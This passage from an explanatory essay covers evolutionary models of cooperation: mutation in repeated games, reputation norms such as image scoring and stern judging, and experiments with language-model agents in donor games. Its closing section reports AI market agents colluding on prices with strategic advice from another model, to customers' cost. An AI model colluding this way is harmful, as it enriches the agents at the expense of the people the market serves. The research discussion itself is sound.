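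Nowak also made extreme strategies more common among mutants. Each of a mutant's four probabilities has a one-in-three chance of being almost 0 and a one-in-three chance of being almost 1, and otherwise takes a random value in between. All probabilities stay between 0.0001 and 0.9999, so every player occasionally makes mistakes.

He tested the model at c/b = 0.95, where a cooperator pays 95 cents to give a partner a dollar. At this ratio win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium, and generous tit-for-tat can forgive only one defection in twenty. Still, with fairly strong selection, a population of 1,000 spent over 90% of its time in a cooperative state for mutation rates between 0.0003 and 0.04. Populations of 100 cooperated much less. In related runs with a nearly identical c/b and strategies that remember two rounds, the median cooperation rate was 54% for populations of 100, 97% for 1,000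 and 99% for 10,000.

Nowak attributes the difference to how long populations stay cooperative or defecting. A defecting population keeps defecting until mutation produces enough players similar to tit-for-tat for them to start spreading. When mutations were rare, this took around 80,000 generations in a population of 1,000 and 270,000 in a population of 100. With a mutation rate of about 0.005, it took only a few hundred.

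Cooperative populations usually collapse because reciprocators drift toward always-cooperate. More mutation speeds up the collapse in a small population, but in a large one it can maintain a mixture of strategies that slows the drift. In populations of 1,000, periods of cooperation lasted up to about 50,000 generations, roughly 2.5 times as long as when mutations were very rare.

The result has limits. At c/b = 0.99, cooperation failed completely in populations below about 2,500, and at 0.998 it collapsed even with 10,000 individuals. Mutation rates above 0.05 overwhelmed selection, while extremely strong selection kept populations stuck in defection. The choice of mutants also matters. Cooperation was much less common across the games Nowak studied when he drew all four probabilities uniformly instead of favouring values near 0 and 1. Low cooperation in a simulation with a high c/b may therefore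 be due more to the population size or mutation scheme than to the game itself.

### Image scoring and its flaw

Reputation models need an action rule, which determines whom a donor helps, and an assessment rule, which determines how observers judge the donor afterwards. The simplest assessment rule is image scoring, under which a donor gets a good reputation by helping and a bad one by refusing. Donors then help only recipients with a good reputation.

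When a donor meets a defector, the action rule requires the donor to refuse help, but observers then judge the donor bad. Suppose that everyone shares the same opinions and is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each encounter. A player with a bad reputation then misses one benefit on average before its next turn as donor, when it can repair its reputation by helping, so a good reputation is worth b. With b = 3 and c = 1, refusing to help the defector saves 1 but loses 3 in future benefits on average, so a donor does better by helping everyone.

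Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, call this the scoring dilemma. Unconditional cooperators replace the players who discriminate, and defectors then replace the cooperators. The flaw doesn't show while everybody is good, since no donor has a reason to refuse, but mistakes expose it. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts that later theorists doubted for this reason that image scoring could keep cooperation stable.

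One repair is to forgive some refusals. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* derives a version called generous scoring, in which observers judge a refusal good with probability 1 − c/b. This matches the limit for generous tit-for-tat, for a similar reason. A refusal saves c and loses a reputation worth b with probability c/b, so the expected loss is also c. Donors therefore do equally well whether they follow the action rule or break it, and nothing pushes a population back if it drifts away from the rule.

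### Norms that excuse justified refusals

A sturdier solution takes the recipient's reputation into account. The table gives the donor's new reputation under image scoring and three such norms.

| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
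| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

A donor can refuse to help a defector and keep a good reputation under simple standing and stern judging, but not under shunning. Shunning gives a bad reputation to any donor who meets a bad recipient, whether or not the donor helps.

In the 2000s, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for stable norms, allowing judgments to depend on the donor's previous reputation as well. With two possible reputations, there are 4,096 combinations of action and assessment rules. Eight of them, called the leading eight, kept cooperation close to 100% when errors were rare and resisted invasion by any rare mutant. The eight include simple standing and stern judging.

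*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) lists what the eight have in common. Good donors help good recipients and stay good. Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A good donor can refuse a bad recipient and stay good, and a bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient.

That leaves three judgments open: a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient. Each can count as good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. Glynatsi and colleagues also give a method for calculating how much a good reputation is worth under any norm. When errors are rare, it is worth b under all of the leading eight, so a donor does better to help a good recipient whenever b > c. The method also covers frequent errors, but it assumes that reputations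 are public.

### When opinions are private

With private reputations, a single misunderstanding can spread. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carl all use stern judging and think well of one another.

1. Carl helps Ana, but Ben misreads this as a refusal. Ben now thinks that Carl is bad.
2. Ben meets Carl and refuses to help him. Ben regards his refusal as justified. Ana and Carl see him refuse a good person, so they judge him bad.
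3. Ana meets Ben and refuses to help him. Carl approves. Ben, who still considers himself good, now thinks that Ana is bad too.

Ben is now at odds with Ana and Carl, even though all three have followed the same norm and nobody has made a mistake since the first step. Under stern judging, the split is permanent. When Ana and Carl help each other, Ben sees bad people helping bad people, so he continues to judge them both bad. Under standing, a more lenient member of the leading eight, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient becomes good. Ben would therefore consider Ana good again once he saw her help Carl, and could then regain her good opinion by helping her.

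Larger populations can split in the same way. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) reports that under Judging, the strictest of the leading eight, the population divides into many hostile groups and cooperates less than under any of the other seven norms. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, found that most of the leading eight failed to evolve under these conditions, and that the rest could not sustain full cooperation. Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, examined every possible rule in their model of private assessment. Many were evolutionarily stable without errors, but none remained stable once errors occurred.

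Generosity works well for tit-for-tat, so it seems an obvious remedy. In *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) tested it in a simulated population of 90, split equally among players using standing, unconditional cooperators and defectors. Observers misread 5% of actions.

| | Standing players judge each other bad | Standing players judge defectors good |
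| --- | --- | --- |
| No generosity | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Observers excuse 5% of bad judgments | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Donors help in 5% of cases where they would refuse | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Generous judging made matters worse because an observer who excuses a defector disagrees with everyone who doesn't, and then thinks badly of those who refuse to help the defector. Generous action helped slightly, but cooperation rates were still not high in noisy conditions.

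Graded scores worked much better than two-valued reputations. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), each player scores every other from −5 to 5. A good action adds one point, a bad action subtracts one, and a score of 0 or more counts as good. One misreading therefore rarely changes how a player treats someone with a long record of helping. With b/c = 5, three of the leading eight, including standing, reached cooperation rates of almost 90% when 5% of observations were wrong and about 85% when 10% were. Judging, which had produced no cooperation with two-valued reputations, stayed above 50%.

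The other four norms, including simple standing and stern judging, still lost to defectors. All four approve when a bad donor refuses a bad recipient, so defectors can regain a good reputation by refusing to help one another. Schmid and colleagues conclude that when information is private and noisy, observers must judge such refusals bad, a fifth requirement beyond the four shared principles. Cooperation peaked at an intermediate number of reputation levels, because too many levels make it slow to recognise a defector. Players in these simulations could choose only among one norm, always-cooperate and always-defect, so the results do not show how the successful norms would fare against each other.

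Stern judging can succeed if observers collect more evidence before forming an opinion. Michel-Mata and colleagues studied a rule they call "look twice, forgive once", in which each observer looks at two of a donor's actions and judges the donor good if at least one was good. If a cooperative player's actions look bad 10% of the time, independently of each other, both will look bad only 1% of the time. With b/c = 5 and error rates of 2%, the rule was stable against both unconditional strategies under image scoring and under stern judging with private reputations. They report cooperation above 99.8% in both cases, which presumably excludes donations that fail by mistake. Requiring both actions to be good did worse than looking once, because two observations give observers more chances to see an isolated lapse.

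Under stern judging, the rule cannot spread from a few players when almost everyone else defects. Observers wrongly give some defectors good reputations, and the few players who look twice waste help on them. Once enough players use the rule, they recognise and help one another, and defectors become less common. When the number of observations could also evolve, and extra observations did not directly reduce payoffs, populations usually settled on two. This was because players who looked more often judged others more favourably, and less careful players could exploit that by occasionally refusing to help.

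## Running the game with AI agents and reading the results

In the models described so far, the researcher writes each strategy as a rule, such as tit-for-tat. In experiments with language models, the researcher describes the game in a prompt and the model chooses a move, usually after writing out some reasoning. The results therefore depend on the prompt's wording as well as on b and c.

### Who meets whom, and who survives

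Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early evolutionary experiment with the donor game. Twelve copies of one model started with 10 units each. In every round they were paired, and the donor in each pair chose what share of its units to give up. The recipient received twice that amount, and agents alternated between the two roles from round to round. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again, for ten generations in all.

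Vallinder and Hughes ran this five times with each of three models from 2024. Over the generations, average final resources rose with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell slightly with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The highest possible average is 30,720 units. If every donor gives everything, the first donor's 10 units become 20, so a pair that started with 20 units now has 30, all held by the recipient. In each of the other 11 rounds, the agents holding the units give them all away and the total doubles. Each pair finishes with 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units, or 30,720 per agent.

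Unlike in an ordinary donation game, the average payoff here isn't proportional to the cooperation rate, because donations compound. If everyone always gave half, the final average would be 394, and if everyone gave 90%, it would be about 13,000. A modest difference in generosity can therefore produce a large difference in final resources, so the share donated is a better measure of cooperation.

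Claude's success also varied between runs. Donations rose sharply in three of the five, where the first generation had given an average of 50%, 53% and 54%. In the other two, it had given 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity to avoid mutual defection, much as tit-for-tat needs a minimum share of the population. Five runs are too few to establish such a threshold.

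It is also unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. New agents rewrote the survivors' strategies rather than copying them. If Claude tends to make any strategy more generous when rewriting it, donations would rise even if survival were random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they did not rule this out. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Selection favoured generous agents in six generations of Claude's best run and two of GPT-4o's.

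Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included the missing control in a different experiment, described in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Their agents solved arithmetic problems, and new agents received rewritten versions of successful agents' prompts. When wrong answers could bankrupt an agent, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When the researchers randomly chose which agents to remove and which prompts to rewrite, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, although the rise was not statistically significant over ten runs. Rewriting alone may explain about half of the improvement. A donor-game experiment could use the same control by choosing the six survivors at random.

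In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, some agents must have met more than once over the 12 rounds. Roles alternate, so half of the agents are donors in odd rounds and the other half in even rounds, which leaves each agent only six possible partners. Vallinder and Hughes state that no two agents met twice, which would exclude direct reciprocity. The repeated meetings probably mattered little, since the prompt gave donors no history of their own dealings with the recipient.

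### Whether the game has a known end

A known last round undermines reputation just as it undermines tit-for-tat, because no later donor remains to reward a good reputation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that universal defection is the only equilibrium in such a game, even if everyone sees every action.

Removing the known end is not enough. If only the recipient sees what the donor did, and the two never meet again, defecting has no later consequences. Zhu and colleagues therefore let each recipient post a public message about its donor. Suppose that recipients report truthfully and that donors refuse anyone with a reported defection. A donor who always cooperates pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the one after, and so on. With a discount factor γ, meaning that each round counts γ times as much as the one before, the total is

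−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

A donor who defects gets 0 from then on. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if γ is at least c/b, which matches Nowak's thresholds for w and q. Universal defection is an equilibrium too. The proof also assumes that recipients report honestly, but they have no incentive to be honest or to lie, because their messages do not affect their own payoffs.

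Zhu and colleagues tested eight models with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, far above the threshold of 0.2. They told the agents that the game would continue indefinitely. They class the last four models in the table as reasoning models, and the first four are ordinary chat models.

| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
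| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |

When the agents knew how many rounds there would be, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, while some chat models still cooperated often. The reasoning models also tended to cooperate more when Zhu and colleagues raised the discount factor. This response to incentives is stronger evidence of strategic cooperation than a high cooperation rate in one condition.

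Two features of the design limit this result. Agents were prompted to maximise their own long-term payoff, but the prompt also included a warning to donors that every future agent would see the recipient's message, which directly suggests that a reputation is valuable. Each agent was a donor only four times, so the experiment does not show whether cooperation would last. The averages for Kimi and Qwen are also uncertain because they come from five runs that differed widely.

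Zhu and colleagues criticise Vallinder and Hughes's 2024 experiment for using a game with a fixed end, in which cooperation is not an equilibrium. That is true of the game, but Vallinder and Hughes did not tell the agents the number of rounds, so the agents could not reason backwards from the last one. One tenth-generation Claude strategy called for larger donations in the final 14% of rounds, although no agent could have known which rounds those were. The criticism would apply to a replication that announced the number of rounds.

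### What record the agents see

Zhu and colleagues' other objection is that the 2024 agents received an accurate record from a central source. Each donor saw what share its recipient had last given and to whom, what that person had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. This lets a donor tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only the recipient's last donation, Claude's gains shrank and Gemini's disappeared.

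Gossip does not need a central record, but agents have to interpret it. Zhu and colleagues had recipients write a short message in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. When they replaced the messages with an undefined 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply. Even when the signals were defined, several models cooperated less than with written messages. They also added two agents who always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than this pair, partly because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

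Showing agents a longer history can reduce cooperation when the same players keep meeting. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma, for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 92% with two visible rounds to 21% with 80.

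When the researchers replaced the real history with an equally long record of cooperation, much of the cooperation returned, so the length of the prompt was not the main cause of the decline. They suggest that a single defection provokes retaliation, and that both stay visible to the agents for many rounds and lead to further defections. This resembles the feuds between tit-for-tat players, except that tit-for-tat responds only to the previous round. Asking the agents to decide without writing out their reasoning often made the decline smaller.

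In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues found that most of this sensitivity appears during the first stage of fine-tuning. For each of seven families of small open models, they compared the base model, which has learned only to predict text; a version fine-tuned on example responses; and a final version trained further on preferences or rewards. Across six games, raising the number of visible rounds from two to 40 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after fine-tuning on examples and 11 points in the final versions.

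Language models can also assign reputations by judging other people's behaviour. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short scenarios in which someone helps or refuses to help a person whom the model already considers good or bad. The model then judged the potential helper good or bad. Nearly all the models approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing them, but they disagreed about how to treat bad people. Most models' judgements fell between image scoring and simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

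The researchers then used these judgments as the social norm in a simulated population of 100, with b/c = 5 and error rates of 1%. The language models did not play the game. With public reputations, cooperation reached about 96% near stern judging, 75% near simple standing and 51% near image scoring. Llama 3.3 70B's norm, which was close to stern judging, did best. With private reputations, the same norm produced almost no cooperation, as earlier work on stern judging predicts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to image scoring, produced moderate cooperation in both cases.

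A developer therefore cannot choose the best judge without knowing whether its users will share one set of reputations. Instructing models to promote cooperation does not solve the problem. When Pires and colleagues told models that their judgments could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved toward image scoring. Image scoring helps when reputations are private but falls well short of the best norm when they are public.

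Agents that learn by trial and error have a different difficulty with reputations. A donation changes what observers think, which changes how later partners act, and agents using standard reinforcement-learning methods have trouble linking a later reward to the original donation. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, agents trained with these methods ended up donating almost nothing. In the paper's alternative method, the learner models the other players from their public behaviour and calculates how its own actions and messages would affect its future rewards. This learner earned 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark, or 79% when no pair met more than once. Because the other players followed fixed strategies, the experiment shows that an agent can learn to use an existing reputation system, but it doesn't show whether a group of learners would create one.

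### Cooperation or indifference to payoffs

The donation game in *Coopshift* has three players. Each cooperator loses c and gives b to each of the other two, so the group gains whenever 2b exceeds c. Liu and colleagues varied 2b/c from 1.1 to 2.4, so b was larger than c only at the highest setting. With 40 visible rounds, the base models cooperated about 54% of the time and the final versions about 9% to 12%.

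The base models' average cooperation rate stayed at 53% or 54% across the whole range of benefits, and the individual models behaved very differently from one another, so the results don't show that training destroyed a natural tendency to cooperate. The table gives cooperation rates at the highest and lowest benefit.

| Model family | Base, highest | Base, lowest | Final, highest | Final, lowest |
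| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeekMath | 95.9% | 96.0% | 5.8% | 3.7% |
| Llama/Tülu 3 | 91.4% | 92.6% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Mistral/Zephyr | 47.1% | 47.2% | 19.0% | 12.3% |
| InternLM2 | 43.0% | 42.7% | 41.1% | 32.9% |
| OLMo 3 | 2.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 1.0% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Three base models almost always cooperated, two cooperated a little less than half the time, and two almost never cooperated, so none cooperated at a steady rate near 54%.

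A far-sighted player could cooperate at every setting, so a flat rate does not by itself prove indifference. The agents knew that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, so they could expect 99 more. If the others respond to a defection by never cooperating again, a defector saves c once and loses 2b − c in every later round. Even at the lowest benefit, the expected later losses total 9.9c.

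The other games make that explanation unlikely for some models. The SmolLM2 base model also volunteered more than 99% of the time in a game where one volunteer is enough and every additional one pays the cost for no benefit. In the traveler's dilemma, where two players do well if both claim a high amount but each gains by slightly undercutting the other, it claimed close to the minimum. These results look more like a preference for certain answer labels or positions than a tendency to cooperate. The InternLM2 base model chose the cooperative option between 35% and 46% of the time in five games with very different incentives. The OLMo 3 base model hardly ever donated, but its volunteering rate fell from 83% to 30% as the cost rose, so it did respond to payoffs in that game.

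The final versions responded to the benefit only slightly more than the base models did. Liu and colleagues also gave models scripted histories and asked for a single decision. Averaged over all three training stages, the models cooperated in the donation game 61% of the time when told the round was the last and 64% when told there was a 99% chance of another. Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models reacted much more strongly to a known end, so results from small open models may not carry over to more capable ones.

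A model that responds to payoffs may be responding to their absolute size rather than to the incentives they create. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by constants from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Cooperation still shifted substantially in five commercial models, often in opposite directions, and the effect depended on the language of the prompt. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative". The game was not a donation game, because defecting reduced a player's penalty by 2 against a cooperator and by 4 against a defector, rather than by the same amount against both. But the result is a reason to test any donation-game finding at several payoff scales,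 and with the labels and order of the options swapped, before treating a cooperation rate as a property of the model.

### When cooperation is unwanted

The payoffs in a donation game include only the effects on its players. Suppose two competing sellers each decide whether to keep their price high. Keeping it high costs a seller 1 in lost sales and earns its rival 3, so this is a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. If both keep prices high, each earns 2 more than if neither did. If customers pay 5 more in total as a result, the sellers gain 4, and sellers and customers together are worse off by 1. An experimenter who measured only the sellers' cooperation rate would count this as a complete success and miss the harm to customers.

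Vallinder and Hughes argue that cooperation among AI agents is not always desirable, and give price-fixing as an example. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tian in which two market agents coordinated their prices using strategic advice from another language model. Repeated meetings, a visible record of past behavior and no known end can support collusion as well as mutual help. Vallinder and Hughes leave open how to build agents that cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to collude. An experiment on that question would need to include customers' losses in its payoffs and test whether the agents stop cooperating when customers lose more than the agents gain.
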